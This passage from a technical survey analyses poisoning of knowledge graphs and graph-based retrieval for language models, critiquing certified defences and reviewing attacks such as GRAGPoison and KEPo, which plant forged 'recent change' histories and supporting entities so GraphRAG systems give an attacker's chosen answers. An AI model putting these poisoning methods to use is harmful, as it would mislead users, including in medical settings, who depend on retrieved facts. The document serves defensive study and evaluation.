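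*AGNNCert*, by Li and Wang (2025), applies the same division and vote to changes made after training. It runs one trained classifier on each part of the graph separately and counts the predictions as votes. It could guarantee the right label for about 70% of nodes when an attacker changed 200 edges, which takes at least 400 parts by the formula above. Li and Wang also ran it on a graph of 2 million products and 51 million edges. It needs far less training than PGNNCert because it trains only one model. But an edge planted before training could alter that model and therefore every vote. The method also requires a model that uses the graph as input when it makes a prediction, so it does not work with TransE or DistMult.

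### What partitioning would cost a knowledge graph

The experiments with PGNNCert and AGNNCert concern classification. Link prediction would be harder, because an embedding model usually has only the triples to learn from. In a citation network, every part keeps all the nodes and their features, such as the words in a paper, and these features are often enough to classify a node.

If FB15k-237 were split into 50 parts, each model would train on about 5,442 triples. These can contain at most 10,884 of the 14,541 entities, so every model would lack at least a quarter of the entities. An entity with 37 triples would be missing from about 47% of the models on average. An entity with four triples, the average in WN18RR, would be missing from at least 46 of the 50 models.

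Models that lack the entity can only guess, and they may all guess the same popular wrong answer. They could abstain instead without weakening the proof, since an edit would still change only one model's vote. But with four votes to none, the proof would guarantee the answer against only one or two edits.

Many WN18RR answers also seem to depend on a single reversed triple. Only one of the 50 models would train on it, so the other 49 would have little evidence for the right answer. More elaborate voting cannot solve this, because if an answer really depends on one triple, deleting that triple can change it. Certificates are possible only for answers with several independent sources of support, which are probably more common in FB15k-237.

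Computation may be a smaller obstacle. Li, Pang and colleagues warn that splitting the graph could multiply the computation needed for training by the number of parts. For an embedding model, though, one pass over all 50 parts should take about as much computation as one pass over the original graph, because the parts together contain no more triples. The system would still have to store up to 50 sets of vectors and score every query with all of them.

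Surviving 12 edits would be enough against the single-edit attacks of Bhardwaj and colleagues, but not against ROAR, which used 50 to 100 false facts. Surviving 100 edits takes at least 200 parts, and each model of FB15k-237 would then train on only about 1,361 triples.

### A certificate from random subgraphs

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, proposes a certificate for knowledge graph embeddings. The method draws 100 random subgraphs, keeping each triple with probability p, and trains a model on each subgraph. Guo recommends a p between 0.7 and 0.9, so each model still trains on most of the triples. Each model votes for the entities in its top ten, and the entity with the most votes wins.

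If the winner's vote share is q, the theorem puts the number of edits it is certain to survive, additions or deletions, at

Δ = ⌊ln(q / (1 − q)) / (2 · |ln(1 − p)|)⌋

In the thesis's example, q is 0.92 and p is 0.7. The ratio is 2.44/2.41, or 1.01, so the answer should survive one edit.

For additions, a short calculation shows that this is wrong. An added triple appears in 70% of the subgraphs. The theorem applies to any embedding model, so in the worst case every model trained on one of those subgraphs stops voting for the answer. The remaining 30% of subgraphs are distributed as before, and 92% of their models still vote for it. The guaranteed share is therefore only

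0.3 × 0.92 = 0.276

which is well below half. Even an answer with every vote would be guaranteed only 0.3.

For a deletion, the example holds if each model has only one vote. Before the edit, the subgraphs that contain the triple supply at most 0.70 of the 0.92 vote share, so the other 30% must supply at least 0.22. After the deletion, all subgraphs are distributed like those 30%, so the share is at least 0.22/0.3, or about 0.73. Guo's formula is stricter than necessary for deletions.

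The factor of 0.3 follows from a known property of this kind of smoothing. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* that random deletion can produce the same sample from a clean and an attacked graph only if it removes every inserted edge. With five inserted edges and a deletion probability of 0.3, the chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Lai and colleagues raise this chance by also randomly deleting whole nodes, which removes all of a fake node's edges at once. When an attacker added ten nodes with up to five edges each, the two versions of their method guaranteed the right label for 35% and 55% of nodes in some tests, while two methods adapted from earlier work guaranteed none.

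Guo's proof does not close this gap. The short version limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean and attacked subgraphs to |ln(1 − p)| per edit, which is 1.20 here. For an addition, this limit is correct from the clean graph to the attacked one, but it still allows the vote share to fall from 0.92 to 0.276, which has a divergence of only 0.93. In the other direction the divergence is infinite, because no subgraph of the clean graph can contain the new triple. The longer version in the appendix starts from an inequality for noise added to a numerical input and presents the formula for triples as a simplification, without deriving it.

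The appendix also gives the number of edits survived as 5 to 15, which contradicts the theorem. For 99 votes out of 100, the theorem's formula gives one edit survived with p = 0.7 and none with p = 0.9.

The voting rule is also a problem because each model votes for ten entities, so several entities can each have more than half of the possible votes. If the top answer has a share of 0.92 and the runner-up has 0.91, a single deletion could change the winner. For a certificate to be sound, it would have to account for the runner-up's share, or each model would have to cast only one vote.

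The table shows the answer's guaranteed share of the vote after one edit, if each model has one vote and the answer starts with a share of 0.92. The answer is safe only if its share stays above 0.5.

| Triples kept | Triples per model, FB15k-237 | After one addition | After one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 245,000 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 70% | about 190,000 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 50% | about 136,000 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
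| 30% | about 82,000 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 10% | about 27,000 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

A guarantee against even one addition requires each model to train on fewer than half of the triples, which rules out the whole range Guo recommends. Training each model on 10% of the triples would cover up to five additions, but a vote share of 0.92 would be much harder to reach with so little data. Partitioning involves the same trade-off. With 50 parts, an added triple reaches only one of the 50 models, compared with about 70 of 100 in Guo's example.

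Guo also reports experiments, which do not depend on the theorem. Voting cut the success rate of MaSS, an existing attack, against TransE from 92.3% to 8.7%. An adaptive attack that concentrated its edits on well-connected entities succeeded 14.3% of the time. These test results suggest that voting is a useful defence, but they are not a guarantee, and a better attack could succeed more often. Few answers would have qualified for a certificate, because the formula requires a vote share of about 0.92 for a single edit, and RotatE, which gave the most stable rankings, averaged 0.71.

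## Graphs built from text for language models

Most attacks described so far change triples directly. If software extracts the graph from documents, an attacker can instead plant or alter sentences in those documents.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and adds them to a language model's prompt. GraphRAG turns the documents into a knowledge graph and then retrieves from the graph. Microsoft GraphRAG was the original system, and LightRAG, nano-GraphRAG and HippoRAG 2 are later variants.

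### From a document to an answer

Suppose a user asks who wrote Bulgaria's anthem. One page in the collection says that the anthem is Mila Rodino, and another says that Tsvetan Radoslavov wrote Mila Rodino in 1885. Neither page answers the question alone, so the system has to connect them.

The software first cuts the pages into chunks. For each chunk, a language model lists the entities and relations it finds and writes a short description of each. A false sentence can become a triple at this step, but the model may skip it. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model tends to keep the accurate version when it reads the true and false versions together. Hidden instructions to the language model, another way of attacking plain RAG, usually contain no meaningful entities or relations. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they therefore fail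 to enter the graph.

The software next merges the small graphs from all the chunks, joining mentions that seem to refer to the same thing. This attaches a false sentence about the anthem to the same entity as everything else about Bulgaria, so it can affect answers to questions worded quite differently from the planted text. The true statements attached to that entity dilute the false one's effect. An attacker can also interfere with the merging by changing how a text refers to something, so that one entity becomes two.

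An algorithm then groups closely linked entities into communities, and the language model writes a summary of each. A falsehood that gets into a summary can affect answers to questions about the whole subject. A single false sentence seldom has this effect, because its entities tend to form a small community with few links to the rest of the graph.

For a question about particular entities, the system runs a local search. It picks the entities whose descriptions are most similar to the question and collects their relations. It puts relations between two picked entities ahead of other relations, and within each group it ranks entities with many links higher. If "Despacito" is new to the graph, it has only one link and ranks low, unless the attacker plants more sentences that mention it. For a question about the whole collection, the system runs a global search, which ranks communities by how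 relevant their summaries are. A few planted sentences have little effect on that ranking.

Finally, the language model reads the search results and writes an answer. If both anthems appear, it can reject the one that conflicts with the other results or with what it learned in training. A planted claim that the anthem has changed avoids this check, because the two anthems no longer contradict each other.

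### Older attacks on the new systems

PoisonedRAG, an attack on plain RAG, plants short texts that each repeat a target question and give a wrong answer. Liang and colleagues planted five of these texts per question, using four sets of about 300 questions that each require a chain of facts to answer. The systems under attack used GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the share of target questions they got wrong. The last column is for GRAGPoison, an attack that Liang and colleagues designed for graphs.

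| Questions | PoisonedRAG on plain RAG | PoisonedRAG on Microsoft GraphRAG | GRAGPoison on Microsoft GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (general knowledge) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cyber-security | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

The graph lowered PoisonedRAG's success by 11 to 31 points. In the anthem example, PoisonedRAG would link Bulgaria directly to a false author. The true path through Mila Rodino would still be in the graph, and its entities would probably have more links, so it would usually outrank the false link.

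These rates count every wrong answer as a successful attack, including answers the system would have got wrong without one. They therefore overstate the damage, but they can still be used to compare attacks on the same questions.

### One false fact for many questions

GRAGPoison attacks links in the middle of the path. If the graph lists "Despacito" as Bulgaria's anthem, the system will also get the anthem's author, date and language wrong.

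The attacker needs a list of target questions but no access to the documents or the graph. A language model breaks each question into steps and predicts which relations the question depends on. A greedy algorithm picks the relation that the most questions share, removes those questions from the list and repeats. If five questions depend on the anthem, three on the capital and two on the currency, three false facts cover all ten. In the main tests with GPT-4o as the attacker's model, each false fact covered 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average. An operator could run the same calculation on logged questions to decide which facts to verify first.

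GRAGPoison also counters the two main kinds of dilution. It plants extra entities linked to the false entity, which raises the false entity's rank in retrieval. Adding three of these improved the success rate by 40% to 60%. It also presents the false fact as a recent change, dated later than the language model's training data, which should make the model less likely to rely on what it learned in training. Leaving out the timing of the change lowered success by 18 points on average, more than leaving out any other element.

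The headline success rate of 98% is for cyber-security questions and an attacker who knows the graph. The rate was still 96% when the attacker did not know the graph, so keeping it secret gave very little protection. A larger document collection did not help much either, as the rate fell only from 92.5% with a quarter of the MuSiQue collection to 89.2% with all of it.

GRAGPoison needed less planted text than PoisonedRAG, with a reduction of 16% to 32% when using GPT-4o. The paper's introduction gives the reduction as 68%, which looks like a mistake, because in the best of these cases GRAGPoison used 68% as much text as PoisonedRAG.

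### KEPo and the forged history

Chen and colleagues extend the idea of a recent change. Their attack, KEPo, fabricates a series of events leading from the system's current answer to the attacker's answer, along with an earlier stage and some background. Because the story includes the true fact, the planted text becomes linked to the established part of the graph.

Chen and colleagues explain the effect with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text Y of |Y| tokens (words or parts of words) that follows a text X, it is

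perplexity(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Suppose a bare false claim has 20 tokens and, given the true facts, a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. Its perplexity is 100. If a 20-token history with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ comes before the claim, and the claim is almost certain once the model has read that history, the perplexity of all 40 tokens is 10^(30/40), or about 5.6.

Much of this reduction comes from the assumption. Even if the history were as improbable as the bare claim, the perplexity would fall to 10, because the same improbability is spread over twice as many tokens. The experiments are better evidence that the history matters. In LightRAG's local search, with questions about stories, removing the forged history lowered KEPo's success rate from 63% to 37%.

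The next table gives average success over three question sets. Here an attack succeeds only if the system gives the attacker's chosen answer.

| System | PoisonedRAG | GRAGPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 79.8% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
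| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 46.9% | 61.7% |

GRAGPoison does much worse here than in its designers' tests. The type of search and the questions seem to matter more than the stricter definition of success. The definition cannot be the main reason, since Liang and colleagues also tested for chosen answers and reported 74% to 95%. (Oddly, PoisonedRAG's scores in that test are identical to its scores when any wrong answer counted.) On MuSiQue, GRAGPoison reached 80% in local search, not far from the original 89%, but only 7% in global search, where KEPo reached only 10%.

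*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a thesis, notes that each attack on these graphs has had its own testbed and criterion for success. It aims to compare false shared relations with planted passages using the same documents, budget and scoring. Until such comparisons exist, a success rate from one paper is a poor guide to how another system would fare.

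### Edits to existing text

*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces two attacks for an attacker who can edit a page but not add one. GPT-4o-mini built the graphs in both.

The untargeted attack changes pronouns and other referring expressions so that the software no longer merges mentions of the same entity. Each sentence still reads naturally, but chains of facts break. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on Microsoft GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. Replacing words with synonyms, an older method, lowered accuracy only to 85% on both.

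These figures come from a small sample. Wen and colleagues wrote 20 to 30 questions per document, and every accuracy in this comparison is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with a set of 20 questions. If there were 20, the attack on Microsoft GraphRAG reduced the number of correct answers from 19 to 10.

The share of text changed is also probably larger than the reported "fewer than 0.05%", though still very small. Wen and colleagues report 94,496 words for *The Little Prince*, but English translations have about 17,000, so that figure is more likely a count of characters. The 32 changed words would then be about 0.2% of the book. If the count for the other document, Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian War, has the same error, its 60 changed words would be about 0.25% of the article.

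In Microsoft GraphRAG's graph of the war article, 56% of the original entities and 28% of the original links remained. Wen and colleagues don't compare these results with a second graph built from the unedited article. Language models don't always extract the same triples from the same text, so the attack may not have caused all of the difference.

The targeted attack looks for a small community in which the target entity is central, then uses a language model to rewrite a few passages about that entity and its neighbours. It produced the attacker's answer for 90% to 93% of questions on three documents. The success rate was 56% with one passage rewritten, 81% with two and 91% with three. Wen and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the graph, but the method uses the graph's communities and links. The attacker would therefore have to build a copy of the graph from the same text,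 which is feasible for a Wikipedia article but not for a company's private files.

### Triples added to a finished graph

Some systems retrieve from an existing graph such as Freebase or Wikidata instead of extracting one from text. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, tested four such systems against an attacker who can read the graph and add triples but not delete them. The attacker knows the question but not the right answer, and uses only entities and relations already in the graph.

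In their example, the question is which country *Manchester by the Sea* was filmed in. The graph correctly links the film to Manchester, Manchester to Massachusetts, and Massachusetts to the United States. Adding one triple that places this Manchester in England completes a path to the United Kingdom.

To automate this, GPT-4 proposes five plausible wrong answers to each question. A language model trained on Freebase predicts the chain of relations a system would follow to answer it. The program follows that chain through the graph up to the last step and links the wrong answers there. It adds at most 20 triples per question to a part of the graph that has about 4,200.

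The table covers WebQSP, a set of 1,628 questions. Many have several right answers, so the measure is F1, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 100.

| System | No attack | 20 random triples | 20 chosen triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 |
| GCR | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 |
| G-retriever | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 |

The right answers usually remained in the output alongside the wrong ones. RoG's precision fell from 74% to 34%, but its recall fell only from 76% to 64%. As with the embedding models described earlier, an added triple competes with the evidence for the right answer without removing it. A user who sees a list might still find the right answer, but RoG's first answer was right only 48% of the time, down from 80% before the attack.

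RoG and GCR both follow paths through the graph, and both use a language model trained on it. In RoG, that model also writes the answer. In GCR, it only proposes paths and candidate answers, and a general-purpose model, here GPT-3.5, chooses the final answer. Zhao, Chen and colleagues suggest that using a separate model for the final choice protects GCR. This design would be easy to copy, but the two systems also retrieve paths differently, so the explanation needs a direct test.

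The retrievers picked up planted triples for roughly nine in ten questions or more, so any resistance the systems had came mostly from the answering model. Wang and colleagues designed AURA to exploit the same weakness to protect a graph's owner, by making stolen copies of the graph useless.

### Medical questions

Attack success on medical questions varies widely between studies. GRAGPoison caused wrong answers to 76% of the medical questions Liang and colleagues used. Chen and colleagues tested it on Graph-Medical, a benchmark of clinical questions, where it produced the attacker's answer to 29% of questions in Microsoft GraphRAG's local search. KEPo produced the attacker's answer to 63% in the same setting and 40% on HippoRAG 2.

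PoisonedRAG succeeded on 72% of the Graph-Medical questions in plain RAG but only 15% in Microsoft GraphRAG's local search, so the language model's own medical knowledge does not explain this resistance. The graph gave more protection on these questions than on MuSiQue, where the rate fell from 84% to 54%. One possible reason is that standard medical terms are easy to merge, so true statements about a disease accumulate on one well-connected entity.

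Claims of a recent change also seem less useful to an attacker in medicine than in cyber-security. Leaving out the timing lowered GRAGPoison's success by 5 points on medical questions and by 33 on cyber-security questions. Malware methods change from month to month, whereas the symptoms of a disease rarely do. Treatment guidelines change more often, so questions about treatment may be easier targets than questions about diagnosis.

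A success rate of 15% could still be dangerous in a hospital, depending on what the wrong answer is. These experiments count every wrong answer equally, whether it names a harmless alternative or a drug the patient must not take.

### The age of the language models

GPT-4o-mini, which appears in three of these four attack studies, was released in July 2024. Zhao, Chen and colleagues tested models ranging from Llama 2, released in 2023, to a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. Chen and colleagues tested the newest answering models, including Claude 4 and Qwen3, both released in 2025. None of the four studies tested a model released in 2026.

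Within that range, newer models were hardly any safer. The table shows KEPo's average success over the three question sets when different models wrote LightRAG's answers.

| Answering model | Local search | Global search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen3 | 65% | 50% |
| Claude 4 | 66% | 50% |
| Gemini | 65% | 48% |

Zhao, Chen and colleagues tested RoG with different answering models. The attack cut F1 by 44% with Llama 2, 39% with GPT-4 and 43% with DeepSeek-V3. RoG's own model, trained on the graph, had the largest drop (46%) but still had the highest F1 under attack.

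An answering model is supposed to rely on the retrieved material, and a forged update gives it a plausible reason to do so. Better models could also help the attacker. A more capable extractor will miss fewer planted facts. GRAGPoison's success rate on geography questions was 76% when GPT-4o wrote the planted text and 59% when the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B did. But current models may also be better at noticing that a claimed change has only one source, so these results don't show how current models would perform.

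### Filters on questions, text and answers

Liang and colleagues tried five defences against GRAGPoison.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewording the question | Success fell by 0 to 3 points |
| Letting the model use its own knowledge | Success fell by 1 to 6 points |
| Comparing the reasoning in three answers | Stopped about 10% of attacks on geography and medicine, none on cyber-security |
| Flagging text with unusual perplexity | AUC of 0.53 for text by GPT-4o and 0.68 for text by Llama |
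| Labelling each text with a trust score | Success on MuSiQue fell from 89% to 46% |

Rewording the question fails as a defense because the new wording still leads to the same entities. Comparing several answers catches an attack only if the planted text makes the model's answers vary, and a coherent planted story can produce the same false answer every time.

Perplexity is little better than guessing at detecting planted text written by GPT-4o. Even when Llama wrote the planted text, catching 80% of it means flagging 60% of the clean text. If 100 of 10,000 chunks were planted, an operator would have to read 5,940 clean chunks to find 80 planted ones.

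Chen and colleagues tested three defences against KEPo in global search, and none lowered its success by even one point. Two of them look for or override hidden instructions, which KEPo does not use, so their failure was predictable. The best detector of the edits by Wen and colleagues was a language model that classified each chunk as clean or poisoned. It had a precision of 14% and a recall of 12% on the targeted attack.

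One of Wen and colleagues' detectors compares the meaning of each chunk before and after editing, and it misses nearly all the changes because the attack preserves meaning. A word-by-word comparison of the two texts would show every change. A reviewer would still have to judge which changes are malicious, but would have only a few dozen words to check instead of a whole document.

Comparing the graphs might be even more useful. An operator could build the graph twice from the same text to measure how much it normally varies. If 80% of the links normally survive a rebuild, a fall to 28% after a minor edit to the text would be a clear warning. This check would suit the untargeted attack, which breaks many links, better than the targeted one. No published work has tested either check against these attacks.

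### Recording the source of each fact

Of the five defences, only the trust scores made a large difference. Liang and colleagues added a sentence to every text, rating its trustworthiness 5 out of 5 if it was clean and 3 out of 5 if it was questionable.

This was a favourable test, because the researchers knew which texts they had planted. A real operator has to rate sources without knowing that, and Wen and colleagues' attacks edit pages that most operators would trust. Suppose half of the planted texts are on trusted sites and get the top score. If those succeed at the undefended rate, the overall success rate is

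0.5 × 89.2% + 0.5 × 45.7% ≈ 67%

The attack also succeeded nearly half the time even with accurate scores. The language model could read the scores but did not have to act on them, and the retrieval step ignored them. Liang and colleagues propose a full version that uses trust scores at every step, but they have not built it. It would attach scores to each extracted entity and relation, use them to rank search results, and express uncertainty in its answer when equally trusted sources conflict.

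To make a triple traceable to its sources, the graph would have to record which documents support it, with their versions and dates, and keep those records after merging. The triple (Bulgaria, anthem, Despacito) might then be listed with one blog post from yesterday, and (Bulgaria, anthem, Mila Rodino) with a government page and two encyclopedias. A community summary is harder to trace because one sentence can draw on several documents, so the software would need to record sources for each summary as well.

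These records also help with repairs. When an operator finds a bad document, the software can delete the triples that came only from it and rewrite the affected summaries. According to Liang and colleagues, Microsoft GraphRAG has to reindex the whole collection whenever the collection changes. With a source list, the operator could block the false triple from retrieval at once and rebuild the graph later.

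### Agreement between independent sources

A stricter rule would accept a fact only if several independent sources support it. The rule must count sources, not texts. By default, GRAGPoison plants three texts for each false relation and further texts for five supporting entities, so a system that counts texts would conclude that the false relation had strong support. Texts from one website should count once, as should texts from sites that copy each other, although software may not be able to detect the copying.

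Many true facts have only one source, especially in a company's private files, so requiring two sources for every fact would remove much of what makes such a graph useful. Language-model fact checks against the web, described earlier, have the same limitation.

A narrower rule would apply only when a new text claims that an established fact no longer holds. The system would keep the old fact until a second independent source confirmed the change. GRAGPoison and KEPo both depend on such claims. Like a delay before publication, the rule would also hold back true news. An attacker who knew the rule could plant the false claim on two unrelated sites or invent a fact that replaces nothing, so a test of the rule should include both attacks.

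Operators could also split the documents by source, build a separate graph from each part and take a vote among their answers. The guarantees from the previous section would then apply. But this method would often fail on questions that need facts from two documents, because the documents might be in different parts, and answering such questions is the main reason to build a graph.

### Checking a question hop by hop

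HoG-GRAG (ACL 2026) splits a question into hops, checks each hop for inconsistency, and prunes and repairs the retrieved subgraph before the language model answers.

The anthem question takes two hops, from Bulgaria to its anthem and from the anthem to its author. If the subgraph lists two anthems, a check on the first hop can find the conflict. A check on the final answer alone could miss it, since "Luis Fonsi co-wrote Despacito" is true. The system then has to decide which anthem to remove, but the conflict alone does not show which one is false. If the system keeps the better-connected anthem, an attacker can exploit that rule by planting supporting entities, as GRAGPoison does.

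Hop-by-hop checking should work best against bare contradictions, which GraphRAG already dilutes to some extent. A forged history is harder to catch because it gives the true and false facts different dates, which removes the contradiction. Untargeted edits to the text break links and may leave a hop with no facts to compare, though repair could help if another document supplies the missing link. A convincing test would therefore include forged histories, broken links, and an attacker who knows how the system chooses between conflicting facts.

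## Testing robustness before deployment

Suppose an attack moves the right answer from rank 1 to rank 10 in 200 of 100,000 test queries. MRR falls by 200 × 0.9 / 100,000, or 0.0018, and Hits@10 does not change. If all 200 queries concern blood thinners, a hospital could see a good average score and deploy a model with a dangerous fault.

A drop that small is also hard to tell from ordinary variation between training runs. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) trained seven types of model with five random seeds each, where a seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting vectors. Even accurate models gave very different predictions for individual queries from one seed to another. In an illustration of the problem, three runs have the same MRR, but their top two suggestions for what the drug ribavirin treats are hepatitis and bronchitis,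 asthma and bronchitis, or anaemia and botulism.

Méroué and colleagues measure the agreement between two runs by the share of their top K answers that they have in common, averaged over all queries:

overlap@K = average of |A ∩ B| / K

Changing only the starting vectors, the order of the triples or the negative samples made two runs' top-K lists for a query disagree about as much as changing everything at once. Settings with a better MRR were not always more stable, and voting among several runs helped only a little. A tester who trains one model before an attack and one after it therefore cannot tell whether the edits or the seed changed an answer.

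### Measures to report together

Clean accuracy is the MRR and Hits@k on the unedited graph, for each subject area as well as overall. Attack success is the share of chosen critical answers that the edits overturn:

attack success = (answers right before the edits and wrong after) / (answers right before the edits)

Some answers would go wrong after any retraining, so the test needs a control model retrained on the unedited graph with a new random seed. If 4% of the critical answers go wrong in the control and 31% after the edits, the edits account for about 27 percentage points.

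Damage elsewhere is the change in accuracy on all other queries. A small change does not by itself mean that a model is safe, as the ROAR attacks showed. The detection rate is the share of adversarial edits that a detector flags, and testers should report it together with the false-alarm rate.

The last measure is the smallest edit budget b that pushes attack success above a set limit:

b* = min {b : attack success(b) > limit}

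The table gives invented results for two systems, with a limit of 5%.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean MRR | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Critical answers lost after retraining alone | 4% | 1% |
| Critical answers lost after 20 random edits | 5% | 1% |
| Critical answers lost after 20 chosen edits | 31% | 6% |
| Drop in MRR elsewhere | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Chosen edits detected, at one false alarm per 1,000 triples | 10% | 35% |
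| Smallest tested budget that exceeds the limit | 5 edits | 20 edits |

By clean MRR and damage elsewhere, A looks slightly better. For a hospital that worries about sabotage, B is clearly the safer choice.

Combining these measures into one score would hide such a difference, and the result would depend on the formula. *When Metrics Disagree* (2026) compares several formulas that combine accuracy metrics into a single ranking of models. Rankings from two of them, TOPSIS and EDAS, hardly changed when the metrics contained noise but were much less stable when one metric was missing. Setting a separate limit for each measure avoids the need to combine them.

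### Which triples a model depends on

Deliberate edits can also show which triples a model depends on most. In *Mind The Margins*, Memariani and colleagues used them this way. They gave each training triple a separation margin:

Sep(h, r, t) = f(h, r, t) − b(h, r)

Here b(h, r) is a score that 99% of the wrong tails for the same head and relation fall below. If Mila Rodino scores 8 as Bulgaria's anthem and 99% of the wrong answers score below 5, the margin is 3. Raw scores can be higher for one relation than for another, so the margin compares only answers to the same query.

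An answer can have a positive margin and still not rank first. In FB15k-237, about 145 wrong answers lie above the boundary, so a triple just over it could rank about 146th. In WN18RR, it could rank about 410th. In Nations, which has only 14 entities, the boundary is close to the best wrong answer. Testers should use the lead over the runner-up, described earlier, to find fragile answers.

Memariani and colleagues sorted the triples by margin, then edited 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% or 10% of the graph. They chose triples at random or from one of five bands, from the lowest margins to the highest. To add a triple, they took a training triple and replaced its tail to make a triple that was not in the graph. Seven graphs, six models, five budgets, six ways of choosing triples and two types of edit make 2,520 configurations. Repeating the design with surrogate models and adding 42 models trained on unedited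 graphs brings the total to 5,082.

Deletions from the three middle bands usually did the most damage. Memariani and colleagues suggest that the model has hardly learned the triples with the lowest margins, so deleting them has little effect, and that other triples support those with the highest margins. Triples in the middle matter to the ranking but have less support.

Deletions also tended to do more harm than additions, as in the single-edit experiments. On WN18RR, with a 10% budget, the worst deletions cut MRR by 15% to 37%, depending on the model, while the worst additions cut it by 2% to 14%. An attacker without access to the model may do almost as much damage by using surrogates. At the same budget, deletions chosen with surrogates hurt four of the six models more than deletions chosen with the model's own scores.

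Additions with low margins did the most harm, while those with the highest margins often raised accuracy. ComplEx's MRR on WN18RR rose 15.1% when the graph grew by 2%. Memariani and colleagues point out that the graphs are incomplete, so some high-scoring additions may be true facts missing from them.

Part of the gain could come from held-out test answers being added to the training data, since the selection rule excludes only triples already in the training graph. The 2% budget allows 1,737 additions to WN18RR. If 100 of these were test answers and each moved from a reciprocal rank of 0.4 to 1, MRR would rise by 0.019, or about 5% of an MRR of 0.4. Checking the added triples against the test set would show whether this happened.

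A rise in MRR also does not mean the additions are safe, because a plausible false triple can cause the model to rank a wrong answer first for one query while the average improves.

### Single runs and selected results

Each cell in the tables of *Mind The Margins* shows only the strongest effect among the six ways of choosing triples, and the largest of six noisy results is usually too large. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points and all six strategies are equally harmful, the strongest result will exceed the true effect by about 3.8 points on average. Additions have separate tables for the largest drops and the largest gains, so with the same noise, edits that do nothing would show an average drop of about 3.8 points in one table and an average gain of about 3.8 points in the other.

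Memariani and colleagues report that random edits were rarely the strongest of the six strategies. This is weak evidence that the strategies differ, because random edits would be strongest in only one cell in six on average, or 35 of the 210 in each table, even if all six were equally effective. Better evidence is that the largest gains came mostly from the highest band and the largest losses from low bands, whereas chance would have spread them evenly.

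The results for Keci, a model that generalises DistMult and ComplEx, show why repeated runs matter. The table gives Keci's largest drops in MRR on FB15k-237. The last column comes from a related study that used six seeds per setting and replaced part of each chosen triple instead of deleting it.

| Share of triples edited | Deletions, own scores | Deletions, surrogates | Additions, own scores | Replacements, six seeds |
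|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.9% |
| 4% | 7.8% | 43.6% | 20.2% | 10.8% |
| 6% | 23.7% | 22.6% | 2.7% | 11.8% |
| 8% | 12.3% | 37.6% | 17.7% | – |
| 10% | 60.9% | 60.9% | 9.4% | – |

The edits do not easily explain a loss that goes from 23.7% to 12.3% to 60.9% as the budget grows. The other five models lost between 7% and 18% at the 10% budget. The total of 5,082 allows one run per configuration, and the paper mentions no repeats, so one failed training run could produce a figure like 60.9%.

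The 60.9% in both deletion columns may come from random deletion. Random deletion uses no scores, so one random run could serve as the baseline for both designs. In 17 of the 210 pairs of cells across the two tables, both cells contain the same nonzero loss, which is probably too many matches for coincidence. If the 60.9% does come from random deletion, the most striking loss in the study provides no evidence about separation margins.

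*When Confidence Turns Against You*, the six-seed study by the same group (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues), sorted training triples by raw score into ten equal bins and corrupted some of the triples in one bin at a time, on five graphs with eight models. In dense graphs, corrupting triples with middling to high scores tended to do the most damage. In the sparse graphs WN18RR and NELL, the most damage more often came from corrupting triples with low to middling scores. A low-scoring triple in a sparse graph may be one of the few that include its entities.

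Repeated runs reduce the selection problem but do not remove it. Averaging six runs reduces a standard deviation of 3 points to 1.2, but the largest of ten such averages will still be about 1.9 points too high. The most damaging of the ten groups did more damage than random corruption in 115 of 120 comparisons, but about 109 would be expected by chance if the groups were all the same. The size of some differences is more convincing. At the 6% budget, TransH lost 20.6% on a graph of family relations when the edits targeted the most damaging group and 5.9% when they were random.

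Memariani and colleagues also tested for significance by comparing results from the same seeds. Ten groups, three budgets, eight models and five graphs give 1,200 comparisons. At a threshold of 0.05, about 30 would count as significant drops even if the choice of group made no difference. On the dense graphs, the significant results cluster in the upper groups, which supports the main finding better than any single comparison.

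A tester can avoid most of this bias by choosing the strongest attack on one set of seeds and measuring it on new ones.

### What random errors can and cannot test

Random errors are the usual baseline, but they come in several forms with very different effects. Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks*, compared three of them on five models and five graphs, with five seeds:

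- replacing the head or relation of some training examples
- adding noise to some of the vectors during training
- inverting the labels of some examples, so that every wrong answer counts as right and every right answer as wrong

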